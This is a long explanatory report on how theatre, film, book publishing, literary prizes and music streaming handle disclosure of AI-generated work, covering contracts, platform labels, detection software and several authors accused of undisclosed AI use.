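*Page Against the Machine*, an event organised by Harrison Young, took place in Knoxville, Tennessee, on the same Friday that *Entangled* opened. In each of its nine rounds, a local playwright and a language model answered the same prompt with a monologue of about 100 to 300 words, and actors performed both without revealing which was which. The audience voted first for the monologue it preferred and then for the one it believed a person had written.

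The audience preferred the human monologue in seven rounds and the AI one in two, according to Arts Knoxville. It correctly identified the human monologue in six rounds and picked the AI one by mistake in two, which leaves one round unaccounted for. Young lost a round to the model.

The playwrights' win goes against the blind tests in which general readers preferred AI stories, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the audience had tossed a coin in each round, one side or the other would still have won at least seven of the nine about 18% of the time. People voted by raising their hands, so they could see how their neighbours were voting. Many came from the local theatre scene and may have recognised a colleague's style. The procedure also changed from round to round. Sometimes the organisers used the model's first attempt, sometimes the best of three, and sometimes Young rewrote the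 output and fed it back in.

The preference vote also wasn't fully blind. Everyone knew that one monologue in each round came from a model, so anyone who guessed which it was could vote against it for that reason. The organisers asked about preference first, but people could still guess while they listened.

The evening worked well as disclosure because the audience knew before it arrived that it would hear AI-generated speeches and that the organisers would hide which ones they were. It had agreed to be fooled for a while. Audiences of Improbotics, an international improvisation group, agree to something similar. One actor, the "cyborg", speaks lines that a language model sends to an earpiece, and the audience may have to work out which performer that is.

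### Why open experiments say little about hidden use

None of these productions shows how people would respond to a play whose makers did not disclose their use of AI. The most obvious reason is that advertising AI changes who attends. Rosa reports that AI was the main reason people chose to see the Prague play.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a town has 1,000 regular theatregoers. If they all saw an openly AI-written play, the 200 who are keen on AI would rate it 7 out of 10 on average and the other 800 would rate it 4, for an overall average of 4.6. But only half of the keen group and one in 20 of the others buy tickets, so the audience contains 100 enthusiasts and 40 other people. Its average rating is:

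(100 × 7 + 40 × 4) / 140 = 6.1

A theatre that tells the public a play was written by AI might conclude that the town likes AI-written plays, when most of the people who dislike them stayed at home. If the theatre concealed the use of AI, the play would attract the usual audience, including people who would have avoided it if they had known.

Makers also treat the text differently when they disclose a model's role. The Prague team kept some of the model's racist and sexist stereotypes in the script to give a truthful picture of the technology, and discussed them with audiences afterwards. A writer who wanted to hide a model's role would cut anything that sounded machine-written. Openly AI-written plays may therefore seem clumsier than hidden ones made with the same model, and spectators who come away confident that they could always recognise AI writing may be wrong.

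Because an open experiment misleads nobody, it also can't measure how people feel when they discover they were misled. The Prague play is also a poor guide to present attitudes because it appeared before ChatGPT, when a robot playwright was a curiosity. Rosa thinks public feeling has since moved through acceptance and boredom to open hatred, and adds that many of the play's actors had reached that last stage by 2021. This is one researcher's impression, but it is reason enough for a theatre not to count on AI to sell tickets now.

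### What theatres ask of writers

Theatre's new rules on AI mostly deal with writers, producers and scripts. Rules on submissions, for example, make writers disclose information about a script to a theatre or competition. Audiences are told through a notice in the programme or on the booking page, but there seems to be no common rule in Britain or the United States on how a programme should credit AI.

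Scotland's standard contract for commissioning plays has included an AI clause since 1 April 2026. According to the Scottish Society of Playwrights' *Protecting your work in the age of A.I*, the clause requires a producer to get the playwright's explicit written consent before anyone on the production puts any part of the script into an AI system, even if a director only wants a chatbot to summarise an act. The clause exempts access services, such as captioning, but only when they need the software. The playwright must also put a statement at the front of every draft reserving the work from text and data mining.

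The clause allows playwrights to use AI themselves if the parties explicitly agree. A writer who planned to generate 900 lines should therefore settle this with the theatre when negotiating the commission. The theatre would then know about the AI use, but the clause controls the use of scripts and wouldn't by itself oblige the theatre to tell ticket buyers.

Competition rules can affect AI-written plays without mentioning AI. The Women's Prize for Playwriting required its 2025 entrants to own all copyright in their scripts. A playwright who used AI might meet that condition in Britain, where the law can make her the owner of computer-generated lines, but in the United States those lines may have no owner. A copyright rule is therefore a bad substitute for asking entrants directly about AI. Two entrants who had used a model in the same way could give different answers, depending on which country's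 law applied, and the judges still wouldn't know how much of the dialogue either had written.

Organisations representing writers and performers have concentrated on protecting their members from AI companies and producers. When the British government published its report on copyright and AI in March 2026, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain welcomed the government's retreat from a plan to let companies train models on writers' work unless the writers opted out, according to Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026). The Dramatists Guild, which represents American playwrights, has offered theatre writers a webinar on AI and the law. Equity, the British performers' union, has campaigned mainly over consent and payment when producers copy a performer's voice or likeness.

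These priorities make sense for unions and guilds, whose members stand to lose work, but no one bargains for the audience. A theatre that wants to be open about AI has to write its own notice, which can vary from one web page to the next, as at Versailles and Livermore.

### Screenwriters must be told

American screenwriters have firmer rules. The Writers Guild of America won its first protections on AI in the 2023 contract that followed its strike. In April 2026, the Guild and the studios reached a tentative agreement on a new four-year contract (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The new contract keeps all the 2023 protections, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide that the Guild's western branch (WGAW) updated in November 2026.

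| Situation | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| A company gives a writer AI-generated material | It must tell her so |
| A writer wants to use AI | She needs the company's consent and must follow its policies |
| A company wants a writer to use AI | It can't require her to |
| A company licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system | It must notify the Guild in writing, including about any payment to writers (new in 2026) |
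| The company releases the film | No duty to tell viewers about AI |

The contract's central rule is that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the term for writing that earns pay and credit. If a studio generates a screenplay and hires a writer to improve it, the studio has to treat her as the first writer. Without this rule, it could treat the generated draft as the original and pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. The generated draft also can't count as source material when the Guild decides the credits.

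This protection covers material that nobody has previously published or exploited, so it might not apply if a studio adapted an AI-generated novel already on sale. Coral Hart alone has published hundreds of such novels.

The rule that protects the screenwriter may leave viewers less informed. If she kept half the generated dialogue, the film could still credit her as its only writer, because the model can't receive a writing credit. The studio had to tell her where the dialogue came from, but it doesn't have to tell viewers. These terms allow it to add a line about AI at the end of the film, though the screenwriter might object if the line made people think less of her work.

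A writer who chooses to use AI must tell the company and get its consent. Again, the contract does not require anyone to tell viewers, because its duties are owed only to the employers and employees it covers.

### Awards and a cancelled premiere

Film awards could give producers another reason to disclose AI use, depending on what the organisers ask. Under the Academy's rules for the Oscars presented in March 2026, generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. The Academy asked voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. Voters can hardly do that unless they are told how the film was made, and even then the information would reach them and not the public. The Academy revises its rules every year, so films released in 2026 compete under later rules.

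The Swiss director Peter Luisi made *The Last Screenwriter* (2024) from a script generated by ChatGPT, which the film openly credited as its writer. The story is about a screenwriter who discovers that an AI system writes better than he does. The Prince Charles Cinema in London agreed to host the premiere in June 2024, then cancelled it after customers complained. The cinema said many of them were concerned about "the use of AI in place of a writer".

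The people who complained hadn't seen the film, so they were objecting to how Luisi had made it rather than to its dialogue. They knew how he had made it only because he had told them, and he could probably have kept his premiere by putting his own name on the script. Others lost the chance to see the film there and judge it for themselves. The complaints came from one cinema's most motivated customers and don't show what most filmgoers think, but a cinema may act on them anyway.

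## Practice in book publishing

As with film, the rules about AI in book publishing mostly govern what agents, publishers and bookshops tell each other, and readers rarely learn what was disclosed.

### Where the information stops

The table shows who usually has to report AI-generated material in Europe and the United States, leaving aside copyright registration.

| Who used AI or knows about it | Whom they must tell |
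|---|---|
| An author with a publisher | The publisher, if the contract requires it |
| A cover artist | The publisher, if the contract requires it |
| A self-publishing author | Amazon, if she uses its publishing service |
| A publisher | Nobody, unless its contract with the author requires it |
| A retailer | Nobody |

Publishers send retailers the details of each book in a standard format called ONIX, which has a code for AI contributors. A publisher could therefore report a model's role in the same file as the price and page count, but it isn't required to.

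Retailers sometimes investigate AI-generated books themselves. Galaxus' *Made by humans* reports that the online shop removed almost 1,000 of them from its range after an employee looked into the problem. Many AI-generated books lacked even an imprint, the publisher's details that the law requires. Sellers who ignore that rule would probably ignore a labelling rule too.

### Amazon's self-publishing rule

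Authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, must report AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* gives 6 September 2023 as the starting date. The rule applies to new books and to edited books that are republished, so unchanged books that were already on sale need no declaration. It covers text, images and translations, so a novelist who wrote every word herself must still report an AI-generated cover.

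The upload form introduced with the rule has separate questions for text, images and translations. Authors can say whether AI produced some sections or the entire work, and how heavily they edited the result. If they answer honestly, Amazon learns more about a book than readers would from most of the labels proposed for them.

Amazon doesn't show readers what authors disclose about their use of AI. It requires authors to "inform us", and its guidelines don't mention informing anyone else. Luminare Press (2023), which helps authors self-publish, thought Amazon's question was "just for information gathering", and readers still see no sign of another purpose.

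Amazon labels AI elsewhere in its shop. Audiobooks made with its synthetic narrator list the narrator as "Virtual Voice", and ebooks translated with Kindle Translate carry a label with the tool's name. It could label AI-generated text in the same way.

Because Amazon keeps the answers private, authors who fear a disclosure penalty have less reason to lie. But nobody outside Amazon can tell whether they are honest, or how many writers of the heavily flagged books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study reported using AI. Some may not have needed to, because a detector can flag text that a person drafted and a model refined, which Amazon counts as AI-assisted and doesn't require authors to disclose.

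The guidelines allow Amazon to ask for more information before a book goes on sale and to remove books that break its rules. The author can appeal a removal. The guidelines set no separate penalty for a false answer about AI.

Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording throughout, although a trade newsletter wrote in November 2026 that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during the year. In 2026 Amazon did change its limit on new titles, which is now two per format per week. Coral Hart's roughly 370 books in about 20 months average more than four a week, so the cap would cut her output by about half if all her pen names counted together. The cap does not require her to tell readers how she wrote the books.

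### What publishers require

Publishing contracts have long made authors guarantee that a book is their own original work and cover the publisher's losses if it isn't. Clauses about AI make that guarantee more specific. The commercial reason, according to SmarterArticles, is that a publisher could otherwise pay for exclusive rights to sentences that American copyright doesn't protect.

Some publishers go further and ban AI-generated material. Tor Publishing Group, a large science fiction and fantasy publisher owned by Macmillan, forbids it in contracts with cover artists, and at least some of its authors' contracts have a no-AI clause. IFWG Publishing, a small speculative fiction press, has put a ban in all its contracts. In *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026), it promises never to publish text or images "in any way created by Generative AI", but it accepts software that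 helps writers if the programs act as "tools, rather than proxy creators".

A spelling checker is a tool and a model that writes a chapter is a proxy creator, but the announcement's exception doesn't settle harder cases, such as a model that rephrases every sentence of a human draft. An author with such a manuscript should ask about it before signing.

In its published position on AI, Hachette's British company encourages responsible experiments with AI in its operations but opposes "machine creativity". The German academic publisher transcript is more welcoming. Its AI guideline, *KI Richtlinie*, says AI gives authors new tools for creative work and makes publishers more efficient, and predicts that AI won't disappear from the market.

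### Publishers' own use of AI

Publishers often require authors to disclose their use of AI, but don't always disclose their own. The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises an October 2026 investigation by *Wired*, in which bestselling authors spoke anonymously about the largest American publishers. One said that the marketing copy for a novel contained invented quotations from it, and that the publisher "gaslit" the author who complained. Others suspected that AI had suggested revisions that made little sense.

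Macmillan gave its staff a chatbot called NOA in 2024 and encouraged them to use it for emails, market research and brainstorming. It later dropped NOA and has been trying to bring in Google's Gemini. A Macmillan spokeswoman said the company's leadership had not directed anyone to use Gemini for any part of the publishing process, including judging agents' submission letters. Her statement doesn't rule out that some employees do so anyway.

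The complaints come from anonymous authors and don't show how common the practice is. Still, an author who guarantees that her text is her own can fairly expect to know whether her publisher will run it through an AI model, and whether a person wrote the editorial comments she is supposed to follow. Readers have less reason to care about an internal email, but an invented quotation on a book's sales page misleads them about what they are buying.

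Translation affects readers more directly, because the translator chooses every word they read. In 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning, which Simon & Schuster had recently bought, announced a trial of AI translation into English for a few commercial novels. It said it would ask the authors for permission, which protects them, but English readers would still need a notice to know that a model had translated the books.

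### Thélyson Orélien's novel

In *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), a Haitian refugee travels to Quebec. Thélyson Orélien has said he based the book on his own departure from Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, so readers had reason to value it partly as testimony. The novel won the Prix du Roman Fnac and reached the selection for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize.

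In September 2026 an account called "Balance ton Claude" alleged on social media that AI had written excerpts of the novel "almost entirely", citing the detector Pangram. Orélien and his Canadian publisher, Éditions du Boréal, first said they were compiling a detailed record to prove otherwise. The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026) reported that he had abandoned that effort by mid-October.

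Boréal then ordered an outside analysis of different versions of the manuscript. The analysis found "AI markers" in the metadata, the information a file carries about how someone created and edited it. On 21 October Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien and said it wouldn't go ahead with a reprint of the novel due that week. According to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026), Boréal also admitted that it didn't know how much AI had contributed and would "likely never have a definitive answer".

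Orélien denies that a machine generated any sentence of the novel. He says he used AI only for research, began the book in 2017 and finished a first draft in 2019. He called the experience "cruel" and said attributing his text to a machine had put his humanity in question. He also admitted plagiarism in some of his early work and apologised. The plagiarism damages his credibility but isn't evidence that a model wrote this book.

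The metadata is better evidence of AI use than a detector score. But a marker in a file could come from a generated chapter, a corrected paragraph or research notes the author pasted in, and only a generated chapter would contradict Orélien's account of who wrote the sentences.

His dates offered a way to settle much of the dispute. No model in 2019 could have written a coherent literary novel, so a complete draft that an outsider could reliably date to that year would be strong evidence that he wrote it. Comparing that draft with the published text would show how much had changed. A writer under public attack might give up on the record for reasons other than having used AI, and Boréal had already suspended promotion out of concern for his well-being. But his giving up left Boréal with little evidence to counter the metadata.

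The German publisher Rowohlt had planned a translation for spring 2027. It took some time to decide, then cancelled the edition on 13 November. In a statement quoted in idowa's *Rowohlt streicht Übersetzung von Orélien-Buch* (2026), Rowohlt said that literary writing remains tied to the author's own creative work and that undisclosed use of generative AI undermines the attribution to that author.

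Telling the publisher or readers about the AI would answer only one of the two objections in Rowohlt's statement, the one about secrecy. If Rowohlt thinks a novelist must produce the writing herself, it would presumably have rejected an openly AI-generated novel too. Knipphals (2026), in *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*, reported the decision under a headline that called the book an AI-written novel, although nobody had established that and Boréal had said it probably never would.

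### Other books dropped in 2026

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl*, and Hachette reissued it in Britain in November 2025. Readers complained online about overused stylistic features that they took for signs of AI, and the accusation reached the *New York Times*. Hachette then withdrew the book and cancelled the planned American edition. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reports that Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length but made no definitive statement about the allegation.

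Ballard never admitted using AI herself, but she said an editor she had worked with might have, according to The Blog Herald's *Hachette pulled a horror novel from release after the New York Times* (2026). If so, she could have unknowingly broken a promise to her publisher. A clause that covers only what the author did would miss this, so a publisher that wants a reliable answer should also ask who else worked on the manuscript.

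Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, lost even more money. In July 2026 his first crime novel drew bids from fourteen publishers and won a reported $2.4 million two-book deal with Minotaur, another part of Macmillan. On 29 July his agents withdrew the novel. One of them, Marc Gerald, said the agency had asked Falade about AI while it was submitting the book and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed.

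Falade replied that the story, characters, scenes, humour and voice were all his, and offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. The agency's stated problem was that it could no longer vouch for how he had written the book, though it didn't say that AI had written it.

A fourth author, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, denied in November that she had used AI to write *Wild Horse Country*. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reported that she, too, said she could show drafts, handwritten notes and research, and that her agent had dropped the novel.

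A publisher can have good commercial reasons to cancel a book that is probably innocent. Suppose it expects to earn £100,000 from a novel if the author wrote it, but to lose £400,000 if someone later proves that AI did. If p is the chance that AI wrote it, the publisher expects to break even when:

100,000 × (1 − p) = 400,000 × p, so p = 0.2

On these invented figures, the publisher would cancel any novel it thought had more than a 20% chance of being AI-written. If it cancelled a group of novels that each had a 25% chance, three-quarters of the authors would have done nothing wrong. That is a poor standard for ending someone's career, even if it makes sense for the publisher. A publisher could reduce the harm by accurately stating why it cancelled, as Boréal did when it said how much it didn't know.

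### An Ilona Andrews cover

The clearest admission in these cases came from the publisher Tor and concerned a book cover. The novel was *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* by Ilona Andrews, the joint pen name of a married couple who write fantasy. When Tor revealed the cover, readers said parts of it looked AI-generated, and two artists explained their concerns on Instagram. The couple asked Tor for proof that a person had made the picture.

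Andrews (2026) published Tor's answer in *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover* on 20 November 2026. Tor had learned that generative AI had been used in making the cover, "without the knowledge of either Tor or of the authors". It withdrew the design, promised a new one, accepted full responsibility for the failure of its checks and apologised to the authors and readers. It didn't describe the evidence or say how much of the picture AI had generated. The couple asked readers not to attack the artist. Neither statement included the artist's account.

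Both the authors' contract and Tor's standard art contracts already prohibited AI. The artist had also supplied an ordinary-looking sketch, which the couple normally take as a good sign. They now plan to request the project files for all the art they commission. Files with separate layers and earlier stages are harder to fake than one sketch, but checking them takes time and can offend honest artists. Andrews said, "We have to vet every individual painting."

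The case also shows why a notice should name the part of the book it covers. A bare "contains AI" label on this novel would have led many people to suspect the text, which nobody had questioned.

### Rie Qudan

In January 2024, the Japanese novelist Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, for a novel later published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. After winning, she said about 5% of the book was taken word for word from ChatGPT. Some news reports made it sound as if a chatbot had co-written the novel.

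Qudan used the generated sentences mainly as the replies of a fictional chatbot that her characters consult. The novel is partly about how such bland, careful language affects people, so AI-generated replies suit it. Keiichiro Hirano, one of the judges, said the committee didn't regard her use of AI as a problem and that people had misunderstood it.

Qudan's case differs from that of the playwright with 900 generated lines, and not only in the percentage of generated text. Readers of her novel know that the chatbot's lines are supposed to come from a machine. If they assume Qudan invented those lines, they are wrong about how she worked, but they haven't mistaken a model's account of grief for a person's. A note in the book would still have been better than a remark after the prize, because most readers don't follow press conferences.

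In 2025 the Japanese magazine *Kōkoku* published a story by Qudan that was about 95% AI-generated. The magazine told readers this and printed her prompts so they could judge what she had contributed.

### Prizes and magazines

Many English-language science fiction magazines and awards would reject a work written the way Qudan wrote hers. *Clarkesworld*, an American magazine, briefly closed to submissions in February 2023 after banning more than 500 people in less than three weeks for sending it AI-generated stories. Its guidelines exclude work "written, developed, or assisted by" AI tools. This rule is much stricter than Amazon's, because asking a chatbot for plot ideas counts as assistance even if the writer writes every sentence herself.

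The Nebula Awards, run by an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, tried requiring disclosure before adopting a ban. In December 2025 the association announced that works written entirely by a language model couldn't compete, but that authors who had used one in other ways could if they disclosed it. Voters would decide how much that use mattered. After members objected strongly, the association quickly barred any work written even partly by a model. Nominees must still disclose any use of a language model during the writing process, but doing so now disqualifies them.

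The stricter rule gives voters who dislike AI some protection, but only if authors are honest. An author who disclosed using a model for research risked losing some votes under the original rule, but is disqualified under the new one. Critics also pointed out that search engines and word processors now include language models, so a writer may find it hard to tell whether she has used one.

Rules about AI in book covers can punish authors who did not decide to use it. In November 2025 the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards excluded books by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because their covers contained AI-generated material. The organisers had introduced the rule in August, after the designers had finished the covers. Organisers of a fiction or poetry prize could instead judge the text and ask the publisher to disclose how it made the cover.

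Other prizes act only when someone raises a suspicion. The Goncourt removed Orélien's novel after the allegations, while the Commonwealth Short Story Prize cleared Jamir Nazir and gave him the overall award despite a detector score of 100%. Unlike the Nebulas, Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award has long accepted entries written with AI.

The table applies some of the rules to a work made like *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, with about 5% generated text in a chatbot's replies.

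| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Amazon's self-publishing rule | Allowed, if the author tells Amazon |
| Authors Guild model clause with a 5% limit | Allowed if the share is no higher, and the author must tell the publisher |
| IFWG's policy | Rejected |
| *Clarkesworld*'s guidelines | Rejected |
| Nebula rules | Disqualified |
| Hoshi Shinichi Award | AI use doesn't rule it out |

None of the first five requires anyone to tell the reader.

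### Bans, reports to publishers and notices to readers

These rules protect different people, so a publisher should decide whom it wants to protect before it copies another company's policy.

| Rule | What it protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| A ban | Opportunities for human writers and artists; the publisher's reputation | Openly AI-generated work; writers whom someone wrongly accuses |
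| A duty to tell the publisher | The publisher's money, rights and freedom to refuse | Readers, if the publisher keeps the answer to itself |
| A notice to readers | Readers' ability to choose; accurate credit | The author's sales, if readers dislike AI |

A ban makes most sense where places are limited. A magazine that prints six stories a month has to reject a human-written story for every AI-generated one it accepts, and disclosing the use of AI wouldn't give the rejected writer her place back. Editors also have to read the submissions, and IFWG complained that AI-generated ones were wasting its time. But a ban doesn't help readers who want openly AI-generated novels, and it gives writers who break it a strong reason not to disclose their use of AI.

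Requiring authors to tell the publisher about AI use works better for mixed cases, because the author can explain what the model did before anyone decides whether to accept the book. The publisher also needs that explanation to give readers an accurate notice. The author needs to know the consequences before she answers, including whether the publisher will pass her account on to readers.

Only a notice lets buyers act on their own views, and a publisher can combine it with the other rules. It could require a full account of AI use from everyone who worked on a book, refuse generated prose in its literary fiction and still accept a generated cover, as long as the book's sales page disclosed it. If it sold another novel that, like Qudan's, included a chatbot's replies, it could print a sentence under the title saying that ChatGPT had supplied those replies.

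## Practice in recorded music

A sentence under a novel's title can explain how AI was used because most readers care mainly about the text. A recording, however, involves writing lyrics and a tune, singing, playing instruments and mixing. A model can now do any of these jobs, so two songs that both "contain AI" may have no generated part in common.

Some uses of AI in music process existing recordings without generating new material. The Beatles released "Now and Then" in 2023 after machine-learning software had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home tape. A yes-or-no AI label would have grouped it with songs made by typing one prompt into Suno, which generates complete recordings. Spotify objected to that kind of label in September 2025, arguing that the industry shouldn't have to classify every song as "is AI" or "not AI".

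### One song from the studio to the listener's phone

Suppose the play with 900 generated lines ends with a song, which the playwright releases as a recording. She wrote the words and sings them. A model composed the tune and generated the piano, bass and drums, and a sound engineer mixed the track.

She can report all this through a standard from Digital Data Exchange (DDEX), which sets the format that record labels, distributors and streaming services use to exchange information about recordings. DDEX added fields for AI in September 2025. According to Interspace Music, it chose to let the rights holder declare AI use for each creative element rather than tick a single checkbox. The table uses the categories listed by Dynamoi, a music promotion company.

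| Part of the song | Who made it | What she declares |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | The playwright | Nothing |
| Tune | The model | AI composition |
| Voice | The playwright | Nothing |
| Piano, bass and drums | The model | AI instrumentation |
| Mixing | The engineer | Nothing |

She can't enter this on Spotify herself. She gives it to her distributor, the company that delivers her recording to the services, and the distributor includes it in the electronic message sent with the audio. Sound Credit, which offers its own tool for AI credits, says version 4.3.2 of DDEX's message format can carry the information. If she had a record contract, her label would handle this step.

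Spotify began showing AI credits in April 2026, starting with customers of the distributor DistroKid, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* reported. The credits can show, for example, that AI supplied a song's instruments. Spotify's instructions to distributors limit them to the mobile app during the trial, so people listening on a computer don't see them. The credits don't appear on the artist's profile or as a label on the whole track, and nobody has to add them to older songs.

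Spotify asks for a credit when AI has "fully" generated a role. This rule is clear for the playwright's drums, but less clear for lyrics when she wrote the verses and a model wrote the chorus. She might list the model as a second lyricist, since several contributors can share a role, or decide that AI didn't fully generate the role and report nothing.

These credits come closer to the proposed programme note than any label on a book, because they separate the words from the tune and the singer from the band. They still don't show whether she chose the tune from 40 versions or took the first. They also depend on her honesty, since disclosure is optional. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* reports Spotify's warning that a missing credit doesn't mean nobody used AI.

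### Declaring AI use and detecting it

Apple Music also started with voluntary declarations. In March 2026 it introduced separate tags for AI use in artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Listeners couldn't see the tags, and PPC Land found no method for verifying them in Apple's technical specifications.

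Apple tightened the rule on 20 August. Alston (2026) reported in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* that labels and distributors must now tag anything in which AI created "a material portion", and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* explains that using an AI tool somewhere in the process doesn't by itself require a tag. The playwright's song almost certainly needs one, but it's unclear whether a song with a single generated drum loop would.

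Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated music, without relying on anyone to declare it. The software looks for traces that generative models leave in audio, which people usually can't hear. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the software misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human ones. Deezer has used the software since January 2025 and has shown listeners an AI tag since June 2025.

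By June 2026 Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on the busiest days. At that volume, its detection software would miss roughly 180 generated tracks a day. If about as many human tracks arrived, it would also wrongly flag up to nine of them a day, which could add up to more than 3,000 a year. Deezer reduces such errors by tagging albums instead of single tracks, but listeners then can't tell which songs the tag refers to.

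Software that examines sound also can't identify who wrote a song. If a model wrote the words and tune but people sang and played them, the recording contains no generated audio to detect. Listeners could learn of the model's role from Spotify's credits or Apple's composition tag if somebody declared it.

YouTube Music began labelling AI songs on 14 October 2026. It applies the label to songs "created primarily using generative AI", for example those whose composition and vocals both came from a model (Li, 2026, *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*). YouTube identifies these songs with its own tools and help from music partners. Songs with minimal AI use could escape the label (McNeal, 2026, *Hate AI songs?*). Tapping the label opens an explanation such as "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." That wording doesn't tell listeners whether they are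 hearing a real singer's altered voice or a fully generated one.

In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. It asks users to report suspected cases and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone, which gives a wrongly accused musician little protection.

Spotify has introduced labels for artists as well as songs. Its "Verified by Spotify" badge marks artists Spotify believes are human. In August 2026, it announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles that present a realistic AI-generated person as the artist, and planned to show it from mid-September. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, and Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with those that have larger audiences. An artist who gets the badge after a review can appeal.

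The AI Persona badge addresses fake identities, the same deception as giving an invented author a photograph and a childhood. It concerns how the artist is presented, not how the music was made, so a guitarist who played every note but presented a generated face as their own could receive it, while a fully generated band with a cartoon portrait might not.

| Service | Who declares AI use | Who checks | What listeners see | Effect on recommendations or payment |
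|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Nobody has to | Deezer's software | AI tag on the album | No recommendations; no payment for fraudulent plays |
| Spotify's AI credits | The artist, through a label or distributor, if willing | No announced check | Credits for separate roles, on phones | None announced |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | The artist | Spotify's reviewers | Badge on the profile, in search and in playlists | No recommendations by default |
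| Apple Music | The label or distributor | No published check of the tags | "Made With AI", planned for late 2026 | Apple removes AI songs whose plays are mostly fake |
| YouTube Music | No declaration needed for a label | YouTube's tools and music partners | Label on the player page | None announced |
| Bandcamp | Nobody | Bandcamp, after users' reports | No label, because it bans such music | Removal |

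The playwright's song would therefore get AI credits on Spotify, if she declared her use of AI, and a "Made With AI" label on Apple Music. It would probably get no label on YouTube Music, because she sang it herself, and Bandcamp might remove it. A listener who uses two of these services could reasonably think they were describing different songs. Venable (2026), a law firm, argues that terms such as "AI-assisted" need to keep the same meaning from one company to the next. Over the summer of 2026, record-industry bodies, the Grammys and the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA pushed for a shared labelling system, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026).

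### What a label costs the artist

Whether artists disclose AI use honestly will depend partly on what streaming services do with the information. Spotify has promised not to rank songs lower because of AI credits, so an artist who declares an AI-generated drum part risks only that listeners may think less of it. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day. That figure doesn't show how common honest disclosure is, because one fully generated song could account for four or more credits and Spotify hasn't published the number of generated songs that arrive without any.

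The AI Persona badge gives artists less reason to be honest, because Spotify does not recommend artists with the badge unless a listener has shown an interest in them, for instance by following one. An artist who declares an AI persona loses recommendations to other listeners at once, while one who conceals it keeps them until a reviewer notices, and then gets the same badge with a note that Spotify made the decision. Spotify has announced no extra penalty for concealment, so it will have to rely mainly on its own reviews to identify AI personas.

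ROMBO Magazine reports that Tidal has pledged to go further than its competitors by labelling AI tracks and paying no royalties on them. If Tidal relied on declarations, artists who honestly disclosed that a track was AI would lose their royalties on it. If it relied on detection, human musicians could lose royalties on tracks wrongly flagged as AI, so the right to appeal matters much more on Tidal than on a service that only shows a label.

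Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI-generated music but not for fraudulent ones, which typically come from software that plays a song repeatedly to collect royalties. In 2025, up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Deezer now also removes AI tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. If most of an AI-generated song's plays are fraudulent, Apple removes the song after a person reviews the case.

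Streaming fraud is a good reason to withhold payment, but it is a poor argument for telling listeners that a song is AI-generated. Fake plays take just as much money from other musicians when a human made the recording, and an AI-generated song with real fans involves no fraud. Detecting AI-generated songs does help streaming services find fraud, because fraudsters can generate thousands of songs cheaply, but the services could do this without showing listeners a label.

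### Charts, awards and royalties for songwriters

In July 2026 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, proposed rules for charts worldwide. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) lists three conditions for a song that uses AI:

- The AI tool is licensed and authorised.
- A human primarily created the song.
- Nobody has manipulated its streaming numbers.

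The international record-industry body IFPI has issued principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts. Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* reports that they cover thirteen countries in the Middle East and North Africa, among other regions. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reports that leading independent labels also backed the effort.

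Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) reports that Australia's recording industry association took account of IFPI's principles when it excluded "wholly AI-generated" tracks from its main charts in August. The association's revised code distinguishes AI-generated music from AI-assisted music, according to TechSpot's *AI music can no longer chart in Australia* (2026).

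"Wholly" and "primarily" give different results for mixed work. A song with a generated voice and backing but human lyrics isn't wholly AI-generated, though a chart compiler might well decide that no human primarily created it. The playwright's song is even harder to classify, because she wrote and sang the words while the model generated the tune and all the accompaniment.

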